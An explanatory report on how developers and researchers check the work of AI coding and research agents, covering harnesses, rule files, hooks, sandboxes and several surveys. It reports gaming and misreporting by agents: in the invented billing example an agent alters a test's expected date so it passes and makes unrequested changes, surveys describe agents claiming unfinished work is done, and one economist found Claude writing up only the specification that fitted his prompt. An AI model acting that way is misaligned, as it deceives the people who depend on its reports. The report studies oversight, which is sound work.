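# How users check the work of AI coding and research assistants, and what this shows about the tools' defaults

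## What do AI assistants do by default, and what do users add?

AI coding and research assistants use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write software, analyse data, search the literature and draft text. They do much of this well, but they also make mistakes that a reader of the finished work can easily miss. People who rely on them have therefore added their own checks and limits, such as a page of standing instructions, a list of forbidden commands, or a second model that reads what the first one wrote. We call these additions homemade safeguards. An assistant's default behaviour is what it does when the user has configured nothing. Knowing how much the default already does helps in judging whether a popular safeguard points to something the makers left out.

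### Agents and harnesses

Autocomplete suggests the next few lines of code while a programmer types. A chatbot answers a question and waits, and the user has to paste any code from the answer into a file and run it. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), a file editor or a browser. The AI company Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Anthropic's *Best practices* says that users describe what they want and leave the agent to work out how to build it, and that they can watch, redirect it or walk away.

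A language model only takes in and puts out text, so it cannot do any of this alone. The harness does the rest. It is the software around the model that runs its loop, gives it tools and context (the text the model has in front of it at a given step), and enforces permissions. Some people call it "scaffolding" instead. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, treats the two words as near-synonyms and adopts the field's shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) divides the harness into a part that comes with the product and an outer part that users build for their own project from the product's features. Many homemade safeguards are in that outer part.

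In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the loop that runs in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, the standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If it returns a tool request, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn.

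In this loop, the model never touches a file itself. It sends requests to the harness, which carries them out and can therefore block them. The turn ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool request, whether or not the work is right. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude stops when the work looks done, and that it can judge only by appearance unless the user supplies a check the agent can run.

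### A date error, with defaults alone

Take an invented case. A small firm bills its customers monthly with a script, billing.py. A customer joined on 31 January 2027 and the next invoice came out with the date 2 March. The user opens an agent in the script's folder, configures nothing, and types that this invoice date is wrong and needs fixing. A plausible run goes like this:

1. Read. The agent lists the folder, opens billing.py and finds a function that adds thirty days to the date of the last invoice.
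2. Plan. Months differ in length, so it settles on moving the date forward by one calendar month, and on using the last day of the month when the month is too short.
3. Edit. It rewrites four lines.
4. Run. It calls the new function once, with 31 January, and gets 28 February.
5. Report. It tells the user that the error is gone and explains the change.

Real products work in much the same way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with the model choosing what to do next at each step.

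By default, the agent tried out its edit without being asked, and the harness saved a checkpoint before changing the file so that the user could restore the earlier state. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) mentions in passing that Claude Code's built-in instructions include running tests before declaring work complete.

Defaults also control an agent's commands, though how depends on the product. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent usually starts with no network access and can write only to the current workspace and temporary folders. It must ask for approval to go beyond these limits. Claude Code used to ask the user before most edits and commands. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto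 mode as the default for most subscription plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Read-only actions and ordinary edits in the working folder skip this review.

So the user gets a tested edit, a way to undo it, and some protection against a runaway command. But the fix is still wrong, and the user can't tell that from the agent's report.

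### The same task with five additions

Suppose the user undoes the edit and starts again with a rule file, a text file of standing instructions that the harness puts in the model's context. Codex and several other agents look for a file named AGENTS.md, Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, and the code editor Cursor has its own "rules". The user writes in the file that, under the firm's contracts, customers pay on the day of the month on which they joined, and that if a month has no such day, the invoice is dated the first of the next month. The right answer was therefore 1 March. The agent had guessed 28 February, as a careful programmer might have, and a test built on the same guess would have confirmed it. The rule file is meant to supply knowledge that the agent lacks. Böckeler observes that an agent has no memory of the organisation it works for, and that no check can establish correctness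 if the human never specified what they wanted.

A rule file is an advisory safeguard, an instruction that the model may not follow. Destefanis (2026) points out in *Authoring Agent Skills* that this is so even though the harness always loads the file. Anthropic expects Claude to follow such rules most of the time, but says it may not in some circumstances, such as when a session is long, a situation is ambiguous, or a file that the agent reads contains hostile text. Important rules can also get lost among unimportant ones when the rule file is long.

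On the second attempt the agent gets 1 March right but introduces a subtler error. It still calculates each invoice date from the previous one, so 1 April follows 1 March, and a customer who should pay on the 31st has moved permanently to the first of the month. The user has a test that compares the script's output with the twelve correct dates for a customer who joined on 31 January. The agent might run that test, or it might run a one-line check of its own, as it did before. To make sure the test runs, the user sets up a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a command or when the agent stops. This one runs the test whenever the agent tries to finish, and if the test fails, the agent has to keep working. The hook is an enforced safeguard, a limit or check that software applies regardless of what the model does, and its purpose here is to catch work that looks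 finished but isn't. However, Claude Code overrides such a hook and ends the turn after eight consecutive blocks, presumably so that an agent that cannot pass does not run forever.

An agent testing its fix may run the whole billing script, which emails invoices to customers. The checkpoint covers only changes to files, and nobody can take back several hundred emails. The user therefore blocks the command that sends them, using what Claude Code calls a deny rule. This is a form of action approval, which means deciding whether an agent may take a step, such as running a command, before it does so. The purpose here is to prevent an action that no one can undo. A person, a second model or, as in this case, a fixed rule can make the decision.

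Claude Code users can also type a boundary such as "don't send anything" into the conversation, and the classifier will treat it as a reason to block. But the classifier rereads the boundary from the conversation at every check, and the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary when it fills the available space. The summary may omit the boundary, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants a hard guarantee. Deny rules match a command as written, so an agent could get around one by using a different command to reach the same emailing function. The Codex sandbox prevents this better because no email can leave without a network, but it also stops the agent from downloading things it needs.

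The test now passes and the agent reports success. The user reads the diff, a line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes, and finds that the agent got one of the twelve dates to match by altering the expected date in the test. The agent also changed how the script rounds cents, which the user hadn't requested. Reading a diff is code review, which checks code the agent has already produced, whereas action approval comes before the agent acts. Code review is meant to catch changes outside the request and checks that pass for the wrong reason. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts to delete or force-pass tests that guard security behaviour, such as access control, but it probably wouldn't have caught the altered test, which checks invoice dates.

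After the agent fixes both problems, one error remains. The new code assumes that February has 28 days. The test covers only 2027, when that is true, and the user overlooks the number. In 2028, a customer whose billing day is the 29th will get an invoice for 1 March instead of 29 February. The last addition is a second reviewer, a fresh copy of the model that receives the diff and the contract rule but none of the reasoning that led to the change. It has a fair chance of noticing the 28-day assumption, since it is meant to catch mistakes that someone who has already written or read the code no longer notices. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that a user who tries to fix them all ends up with needless code.

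Böckeler sorts controls of this kind into guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which observe the result and let the agent correct itself. Both are needed, because an agent with only sensors repeats its mistakes, and nobody finds out whether the rules worked if there are only guides. In the billing case, the test and the second reviewer were also only as reliable as the contract rule, so if the user had never stated it, the twelve "correct" dates could have been wrong too.

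### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard can be part of the model's trained behaviour, the harness or the user's own routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, the safety document for a 2025 model, makes part of this distinction by separating model-level measures such as training from product-level ones such as the sandbox.

Training can teach a model to check its work. OpenAI trained one of its coding models to run tests repeatedly until they pass, according to *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025). Training can also discourage destructive actions. OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt these when they came across edits that a user had made while the model was working, so it trained the model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, according to *GPT-5.3-Codex*. Habits like these need no setup and can extend to situations that no rule covers. OpenAI's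 stated aim, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is that an agent should fill in details that its instructions leave open while carefully controlling side effects in the world. An agent fills in a detail when it chooses how to handle a short month, and controls a side effect when it holds back several hundred emails. But trained habits are tendencies and will sometimes fail.

A limit in the harness holds no matter what text the model produces, but someone must state it in a form that a program can apply. "Do not run this command" is already in that form, but for "Get the date right under the contract," somebody must first write out the twelve dates.

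Users do the rest themselves. They save their work before handing it to the assistant, then read the diff and try the result by hand. OpenAI advises Codex users to commit often (record versions they can go back to), run targeted checks and review diffs. Users can draw on what they know about the firm and its customers, but they may also be tired or in a hurry.

The same check can come from different sources, and its reliability depends on which one. The model may run tests because of its training or because of the product's built-in instructions, a hook may run them, or the user may run them afterward. Rule files are harder to classify because the user writes them, the harness loads them, and their effect depends on how readily the model follows instructions.

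### What an added safeguard may mean

Some homemade safeguards add a check that the tool lacks by default, while others make an existing check reliable. In the billing case, the default run didn't bring in a second reader. Claude Code has a code-review command that starts a fresh reviewer, but someone has to call it, so it isn't a default. The agent did check its own work by default, but only on a single date, and the check failed. The user's hook made this step reliable by requiring a test run.

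The contract rule belongs in neither group. It depends on a fact that only the user has, so no vendor could have shipped it. Unlike a missing or failing check, the need for such a rule is not a gap in the default.

Real cases will not always be this easy to sort. The agent could have read the blocked script and seen that it sends email, but perhaps only the user knew that the addresses belonged to real customers. The tool was not at fault for lacking the contract rule, but arguably the agent should have noticed that it was guessing, and asked. Claude Code's defaults, at least, discourage asking, because auto mode nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The user has to supply a missing fact, but the agent's failure to notice that it is missing looks more like a gap in the tool.

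This limits what we can infer from numbers alone when the same safeguard appears in many users' workflows (convergence). If thousands of people each write a rule file, they have a common need for somewhere to put local facts, and the tools already provide it. We can't conclude that they are all correcting the same fault, because the billing firm's file would be of no use to anyone else.

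## How do developers check the work of coding agents?

Developers who use coding agents say they check the code mainly by reading it themselves. Fewer rely on tests, and fewer still on a second reviewer. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users over five weeks in August and September 2026.

The 203 were left after the researchers screened 583 submissions. They recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They removed 122 submissions for faults such as missing answers, duplicates and failed attention checks. Five of these came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. They then removed another 251, all from social media, because the respondents had finished a 20-to-30-minute survey in under 13 minutes. They removed the last seven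 after a manual review, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", presumably pasted from a chatbot.

Screening this strict may have excluded some honest respondents who worked fast, and may have missed some fake ones. But the main results pointed the same way in the Prolific group, where nobody was too fast. Nearly two thirds of the respondents live in the United States, 79% use Claude Code and half use agents every day. Because they are volunteers, comparing checks within the survey is safer than treating any single percentage as true of developers in general.

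### Mostly by reading

When they review an agent's code, 63% of the respondents compare it with the requirements, 56% inspect diffs and 53% focus on understanding the approach behind the changes. Only 38% rely on automated tests or continuous integration (software that runs the tests whenever someone submits a change). 21% get help from another developer and 12% from another AI tool. So the person who gave the agent the task usually also judges the result, and a separate reviewer, like the one in the billing example, is fairly rare.

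Reading the code is difficult, though. Of the respondents, 55% have trouble reviewing changes that are large or spread over many files, and 51% find it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 2% said that they generally don't find this kind of review challenging. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. When a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes into a shared codebase) contains a lot of AI code, 57% adjust by paying more attention to whether the change is needlessly large or complex.

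Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approve agent code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Nearly as many (46%) worry about being held responsible for code they don't fully understand or that no longer feels like theirs. Approving code without fully understanding it was somewhat more common among people who find it demanding to monitor agents while doing other things, or to deal with approval requests and other interruptions. Both correlations are weak, at a little over 0.2, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show which came first. Overload might lead people to approve code they don't understand, or unfamiliar code might make supervision more tiring.

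In the same survey, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, so these developers aren't necessarily careless. Even a careful reader can fail to understand a change. Many of those who review code carefully still often approve agents' actions without looking closely.

### What makes developers step in

Some developers check an agent's work before it has finished the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misread the task or was going in the wrong direction. Other reasons were that its approach was mistaken or needlessly complicated (54%) or that its changes went beyond the request (51%). Some had intervened because the agent was about to modify a file it should have left alone (35%) or run a risky or destructive command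 (34%).

A third is still a lot, given the damage a destructive command can do. These figures count people who gave a reason. They don't measure how often each thing happened or how much harm it would have done, and they exclude commands that a deny rule or a sandbox stopped before anyone had to react.

Respondents most often wanted the agent to stop and check in with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%), where "production" means the live system that customers use. Another common answer was when the agent's instructions were ambiguous (57%). Among people who had corrected a misunderstood task, 66% wanted this, compared with 40% of those who hadn't. Similarly, 63% of those who had stepped in over time or cost wanted the agent to check in when it exceeded the time or cost they expected, compared with 20% of the others. Wu and colleagues conclude that developers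 want pauses at the points where they have seen agents go wrong.

For risky commands, they found no link between having stopped one and wanting any particular kind of check-in. The groups were small enough that a real link could have been missed, but people may not need a bad experience to want an agent to pause before it touches the live system.

Respondents' wish for agents to ask about ambiguous instructions conflicts with at least one default, since Claude Code's auto mode encourages the model to continue without asking. Still, it is easy to tick a box for more questions in a survey, whereas each question interrupts the user in practice, and some of these respondents already find interruptions demanding.

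An agent's own report is not a reliable sign that the work is finished. In the survey, 41% of developers said they often see agents claim to be finished when parts of the work are missing or broken. This doesn't mean that 41% of agents' reports are false, since a developer who gives an agent fifty tasks a week might call three false reports "often". The same share often see over-engineered solutions, and 39% often get output that is plausible but wrong. Sixty-five percent have noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

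### Four kinds of oversight

Long interviews help show how people cope with all this reading. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The researchers and 12 of the developers work at Microsoft. Developers elsewhere were often reluctant to talk because of confidentiality agreements and competition between firms.

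From the interviews they distinguish four kinds of oversight:

- A priori control happens before the user hands over a task. It includes settings, lists of forbidden actions and rule files. One developer regarded the rule file as the most important asset in the whole arrangement and kept improving it. Another just used the default mode and had hardly touched the configuration.
- Co-planning is agreeing with the agent on what to do. Developers draft a plan with it, question its choices and break the work into pieces small enough to test separately. If the agent still doesn't get the point, some write the crucial lines themselves.
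- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent as it works and stopping it if it goes astray.
- Post hoc review comes after the agent has finished, and covers reading diffs, running tests and asking another model for an opinion.

This division arises partly because the interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run. But it still shows how much checking happens outside the review. In the billing example, the contract rule and the blocked email command were both a priori control, and they would not have come up in answers to a survey question about how people review code.

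The interviewees talked most about reviewing code after the agent had written it. One spent a good while working out the code to make a change as small as a font size, because the agent had written it. Another complained that asking for a fix meant starting the review again, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Developers put up with more review when the stakes were higher. One whose code had to fit into a larger system read and approved every line, while others let the agent work on a prototype with little oversight.

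### Four shortcuts, and how they fail

Dhanorkar and colleagues also found four shortcuts that make review manageable. Each one replaces the code with something easier to check.

**Checking the plan.** Several developers judged the work by the agent's plan. One said they cared only about the plan and what the agent did in the end, not anything in between. This is quick and can catch a wrong approach before the agent has written anything. It fails when the agent drifts from its plan. One interviewee had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forget it hours later and decide differently in another part. It also fails when the agent follows a good plan badly. "Move to the same day next month, or to the first of the month after if there is no such day" was a sound plan for the billing script, but it would not have shown that the code assumed February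 always has 28 days.

**Trusting the tests.** A developer who works this way assumes that code is right if it passes the tests, so they look at test results instead of code and ask for changes until nothing fails. Several interviewees pointed out that this is only as reliable as the tests. One thought that developers could stop reading the code altogether if people took full responsibility for the tests and these captured exactly what the designer wanted. Those conditions are very hard to meet, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and an agent's own tests may be based on the same wrong guess as its code, as in the billing example.

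Some developers skim the names and inputs of the functions, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they asked the agent to draw. This can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, and it may be the only realistic way to see the overall structure of a large change. Developers who skim will usually miss a wrong number inside a function. The summary or diagram also comes from the same model, so it may leave out whatever the model overlooked. One interviewee estimated that an agent is wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time, and sounds as confident as usual when it is.

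**Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work.** One developer released a feature in the programming language Go, which they had known for less than a month, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Somebody who doesn't know a language can't tell an odd but correct line from a mistake, so reading more lines hardly helps. Another interviewee gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted their answers more when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but it is weak evidence if the prompt leaves out a fact that both need. For example, two agents that had never seen the billing firm's contracts might easily have agreed on 28 February.

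The researchers at first disagreed about whether these practices were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They settled on calling them imperfect but necessary, because agents produce more than anyone can fully inspect. That seems a fair explanation of why people use them. Whether they are good enough depends on how many errors get through, which interviews can't measure. It also depends on how much harm an error would do, so skimming makes more sense for a prototype than for a payment system.

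### What researchers saw developers do

All the evidence so far is self-reported. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues also observed 13 developers at work for 45 minutes each between August and October 2025. The developers, who all had at least three years of professional experience, brought their own tasks, used their usual tools and thought aloud while working.

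Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made, and the researchers report that all nine were working in areas they knew well. Three others were working in unfamiliar areas and did not necessarily read the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions and what the program did. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and the third used a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it) to find a fault. The last developer wrote the code personally and used the agent to explain how the existing program was built.

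The three developers working in unfamiliar areas couldn't judge the code very well, so they judged its behaviour, which was more useful than the Go developer's reading. This works for faults that show on the screen, but much less well for a security hole or a date that will be wrong in 2028.

Of the 13 developers, five tried out the program through its user interface and five worked from the command line, for example by running tests. Two relied on reading the diff, and the one who had written the code had no agent code to check. Much of the testing was still manual, particularly when it involved clicking through screens, checking a database or working with a program on another machine. A default that only tells the agent to run the tests would not replace these checks.

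The developers also kept the work small enough to check. Two of them had built plans of more than 70 steps with their agents, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time.

Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, who reported changing the agent's code about half the time on average. Of those who mentioned whether agents could produce finished code in one go, without changes or checking, 23 considered them unsuitable and five considered them suitable. The researchers had invited 4,141 people who were active on AI-related projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and only 6% replied. The respondents probably like the technology, which makes their reluctance to use it unchecked more telling.

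The study's title contrasts control with "vibe coding", which means letting the AI write a program without paying much attention to the code. That contrast fits the 13 sessions well. But a developer explaining every move to a researcher on a video call is probably more careful than one working alone, and 45 minutes is too short to show what people do when they get tired.

### How many developers always check?

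Sonar, which sells the automated code review program SonarQube, announced a "verification gap" in a January 2026 press release. Sonar (2026) reported that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI output and "only 48% verify it". The survey had 1,149 responses, all from October 2025, and Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) gives the exact wording.

The 96% are all the respondents who did not "completely agree" that they trust AI code to be functionally correct, including those who somewhat agreed. Many developers would probably hesitate to agree completely with the same statement about a colleague's code or their own.

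In Sonar's survey, 48% of respondents completely agreed that they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it. Another 27% appear, from the chart's layout, to have somewhat agreed, which would bring the total to about three quarters. In the same survey, 95% said they spend at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. The claim that only 48% verify it is therefore wrong on Sonar's own figures.

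ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* made it worse by claiming in its headline that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code. Not always checking before a commit is very different from not checking, because many developers commit first and review later, before the change goes into the shared code. ITPro also cites an earlier survey by Cloudsmith, which sells a service for storing and distributing software packages, in which 67% said they actively review code before deployment.

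Sonar stands to gain if readers believe that developers don't check enough, and its report includes a chapter that presents SonarQube as the essential layer of verification for AI code. To its credit, Sonar also published the answers needed to correct the headline.

Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, ran a much larger survey, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but it asked about trust and not about how people check AI's work. Of the 14,304 people who answered the trust question, 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" (Stack Overflow, 2026). The match with Sonar's figure is a coincidence, since Sonar's 48% is about a habit rather than a condition for trust. Only 6.6% trust AI for many tasks, including important decisions at work, and 12.3% don't trust it for most tasks.

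Stack Overflow counts every answer that expresses some trust, for a total of 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The total includes the 16% who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. They could equally be counted as sceptics, so much of the increase may come from how the 2026 answers were phrased and counted. Our World in Data, a statistics site, notes that Stack Overflow also reworded its question about AI use in 2026. It adds that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

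Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest, since it licenses its archive of answers to improve AI systems and offers companies a product that supplies AI with their internal knowledge. It reports that 93% of respondents consider it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, and presents this as the way users verify answers. But the question measured how important respondents consider sources, not whether they open them.

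In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% use AI to generate code in areas they already know, and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Both choices make checking easier. Developers who know the area have less need to take the agent's word, and keeping agents off live systems leaves time to review their work before it goes live. Daws's *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (2026) likewise reports that developers still use manual checks to decide what reaches production.

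The closest thing to an answer on how many developers check everything comes from three studies, which asked or watched for slightly different things.

| Study | When | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | October 2025 | Completely agree that they always check AI code before committing | 48% of 1,149 |
| Wu and colleagues | August–September 2026 | Say they carefully review most or all agent code | 52% of 202 |
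| Huang and colleagues | August–October 2025 | Observed reviewing every change | 9 of 13 |

Nine out of 13 is 69%, but with so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, and the presence of an observer may also have affected the result. The observations are therefore consistent with the surveys but too few to confirm them. The two surveys agree rather well, considering that Sonar asked about all AI code, including single lines from autocomplete, and only a quarter of its respondents used agents regularly.

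In Sonar's survey, 55% said AI coding tools were in use for code review, whereas Wu and colleagues found that only 12% rely on another AI tool when they review agent code. But Sonar asked what a respondent's team or company uses AI for, and a company may have an AI reviewer that comments on every change while its developers still rely on their own reading. Tests show a similar difference. AI writes tests for 75% of Sonar's respondents or their teams, while 38% of Wu's respondents rely on automated tests when they review. Developers can have tests without accepting them as proof that the code is right.

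### Do developers watch agents while they work?

Findings differ most sharply on live monitoring. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely watched agents work, and most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning. A year later, 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watch the output and intervene when needed.

One likely reason is the length of the tasks. For production software, the interviewees mostly gave their agents small jobs that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. There is little point in supervising a job that will finish before the developer understands what the agent is doing. If developers had moved on to longer tasks by 2026, they had more to watch and more to lose if they didn't. Agent use did spread in that time. Wu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow figures of 31% of developers in 2025 and 59% in a smaller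 follow-up in April 2026.

But the year can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers at about the same time as the interviews, and four of them followed the agent's thinking as it worked. Those developers were sitting in front of the screen with a researcher and had nothing else to do. On an ordinary day, some of them would probably have turned to another task.

The wording also matters, perhaps most of all. "Watch output and intervene when needed" can mean following every step or checking now and then whether the agent is still busy. Some interviewees glanced at the agent's log, which Dhanorkar and colleagues dismissed as perfunctory, but they could truthfully have chosen that answer in the 2026 survey. Who happened to take part in the interviews also makes a difference, because there were only 17 interviewees, 12 of them from one company, and the freedom developers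 give their agents varies much more between people than between kinds of work.

Records of what people do would be better evidence than these answers. Wu and colleagues mention usage data from Anthropic in which experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than newer users did, but also more often let it act without asking. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but not how much they had been reading before.

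Some of the interviewees saved effort by watching for signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One noticed that after half an hour to an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Correcting it at that point often didn't work, and another developer learned to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and begin again. In the 2026 survey, 37% said they often restart sessions that have become too long or confused.

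## How do researchers check AI-written code, citations and proofs?

Professional developers mostly check an agent's code by reading it, while researchers who program mostly run it and look at the output. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from a survey conducted in July and August 2025, and could classify 506 of them. In each account, a researcher describes a recent task, how they used an AI tool for it, and how they decided the output was acceptable. Almost all the respondents work in the United States, mostly at universities, and 40% are student research assistants.

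| How researchers judged the output | Share of 506 accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
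| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Used another AI | 0.4% |

About half the accounts (49%) mention just one check. These researchers wrote in their own words, whereas the developers in the 2026 survey ticked boxes, which usually gives higher figures. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may have compared the result with something without saying so. The team counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account mentioned a test suite. The percentages are therefore minimums, but that probably doesn't explain all of the gap. In the same sample, 29% said they regularly use unit tests (small tests of single functions), but under 3% mentioned running a test suite on the AI's code.

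### Code that runs can still be wrong

Code can run without an error message and still give a wrong result. Suppose a researcher asks for code that joins a table of patients to a table of blood tests. One table stores a patient's number as 007 and the other as 7. The code finds no match, drops every patient whose number starts with a zero, and prints an average that looks reasonable. The user in the billing example could check the contract and see that 1 March was right, but researchers often have no known answer to check against, because they are running the analysis to find it.

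How much this matters depends on the task. Just over half of the people who wanted a plot checked it by looking at it, which is a sensible way to check a colour or a label. For debugging, 31 of 88 accounts mention no check other than running the code. Running it shows that the error message has gone, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the fix may have changed something it shouldn't have. People working on mathematical or scientific computing were more careful, with only 7 of 59 relying on running the code alone.

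Some respondents had no known answer to check the code against, so they created a case where they did. One made two small data files by hand, worked out what the code should return, and ran the code on them. Another used a small dataset with a known regression result. O'Brien and colleagues think the useful distinction is whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the researcher and the AI, such as a hand calculation or the output of an older program. Asking the same AI to explain its code adds no outside evidence.

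The respondents also rated how confident they were in evaluating the output. Their ratings averaged a little over 4 out of 5 and had no reliable connection with the checks they described (the correlation with the number of checks was 0.05). Confidence did correlate with trust in the tool (0.33) and with feeling able to do the task without AI (0.30). Those two ratings were unrelated to each other, so the correlations don't just reflect some people being confident about everything.

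One explanation is that short accounts leave out a lot of checking. Another is that people who trust the tool feel less need to check. A third is that people keep checking until they feel sure, so they might check a hard task three times and an easy one once, and be equally confident in both. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but under any of them a researcher's confidence is a poor guide to how they checked.

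### What changes with agents

Most of these accounts concern chatbots. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62% of the respondents, and only seven people named Claude Code. For Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March of that year and found that 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Among the economists, 39% did. They had recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude, so the true share was probably lower. They don't report how these people check the agent's work.

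An agent can do the most common check in the table itself, since it runs its own code and repairs it when it fails. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* describes a test of six models on 40 statistical tasks. A chatbot that only wrote the code succeeded 84% of the time, while an agent that could run and revise it succeeded 97% of the time. The agent decided when to stop, so it presumably didn't notice most of the remaining failures, and running the code again would rarely reveal them.

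*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), a guide for physical scientists, likewise argues that the bottleneck is moving from writing code to verifying it. It proposes a six-step scale for rating how trustworthy an AI-assisted numerical experiment is. It also warns scientists against distrusting the AI so much that they never submit good work.

### Three economists' workflows

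Several economists have published accounts of how they work with agents. They teach and write about these tools, so their routines are probably more elaborate than most.

The simplest of the three comes from *New tools for research in the age of AI*, a talk to fellow economists by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham of Yale (2026). Goldsmith-Pinkham recommends making a plan first and having the agent question the researcher about it. The researcher then puts notes on the data and the sample rules in a folder for the agent to read, and writes each task as an issue (a to-do entry on GitHub). The agent returns a pull request, and the researcher reads the diff before accepting it. Goldsmith-Pinkham runs the agent in auto mode and admits that this builds up "verification debt", meaning delegated work that nobody has checked yet. The advice is to delegate most where the output is easy to cross-check, and to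 work alongside the agent where it isn't.

Scott Cunningham of Baylor University adds a second agent that acts as a hostile referee. The GitHub user lcrawfurd, in *Referee 2*, has published an adaptation of this protocol, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The referee agent receives the project. It may read and run the author's code but may not change it.
2. It looks for coding errors and records the file and line of each.
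3. It rewrites the analysis in at least one other language, for example in Stata if the original is in R. The estimates have to agree to six decimal places and the sample sizes exactly.
4. It checks that the project is ready for publication, that scripts produce all the tables and figures, and that the statistical method makes sense.
5. It files a report with a verdict, from accept to reject. The author replies in writing, and the referee then repeats the whole audit.

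The unusual step is writing the code again in a second language. Cunningham's instructions, which survive in a copy at OpenSkillIndex's *Awesome-Agent-Skills-for-Empirical-Research referee2*, treat the AI's coding errors like measurement error. If Claude makes a mistake in R, it will probably make a different one in Stata, so the results will disagree and reveal the error. If each version has a 5% chance of containing a mistake and the mistakes are independent, both versions are wrong only 0.25% of the time, and even then they rarely produce the same wrong number.

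That works for slips in the code, but not when both versions start from the same misunderstanding, such as the guess of 28 February in the billing example. According to a summary of Cunningham's *Claude Code 24*, the method suits deterministic work such as merging tables, but not techniques that use random numbers.

Mismatches can also have causes other than coding mistakes. Cunningham had Claude Code run 96 analyses of whether new mental health centres in Brazil had affected the homicide rate, using six software packages in three languages. *He fit the same statistical models with three different software* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that the packages sometimes gave estimates that differed fivefold for identical specifications. The cause appeared to be a calculation that fails on some data. Some packages stopped when it failed, while others dropped the specified control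 variables. I would count this as a success for checking in a second language, since a single package would have produced one plausible number and no warning. But it took someone who knew the method to work out what the disagreement meant.

Later experience made Cunningham less willing to leave checking to agents. In *claude code 53 applied econometrics*, he reports that Claude had been trying different specifications and writing up only one that fitted the prompt. He learned this from a file where the agent had stored its decisions. On another project he noticed missing values that he knew were impossible. Two Claude sessions spent four hours on the problem with him and confidently proposed one wrong explanation after another. The cause was a different version of the statistics package on the new computer. Cunningham found the fault because he was going through a checklist he teaches, which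 includes stating exactly what quantity the study should estimate and plotting the raw averages before fitting anything. He now relies more on such checklists.

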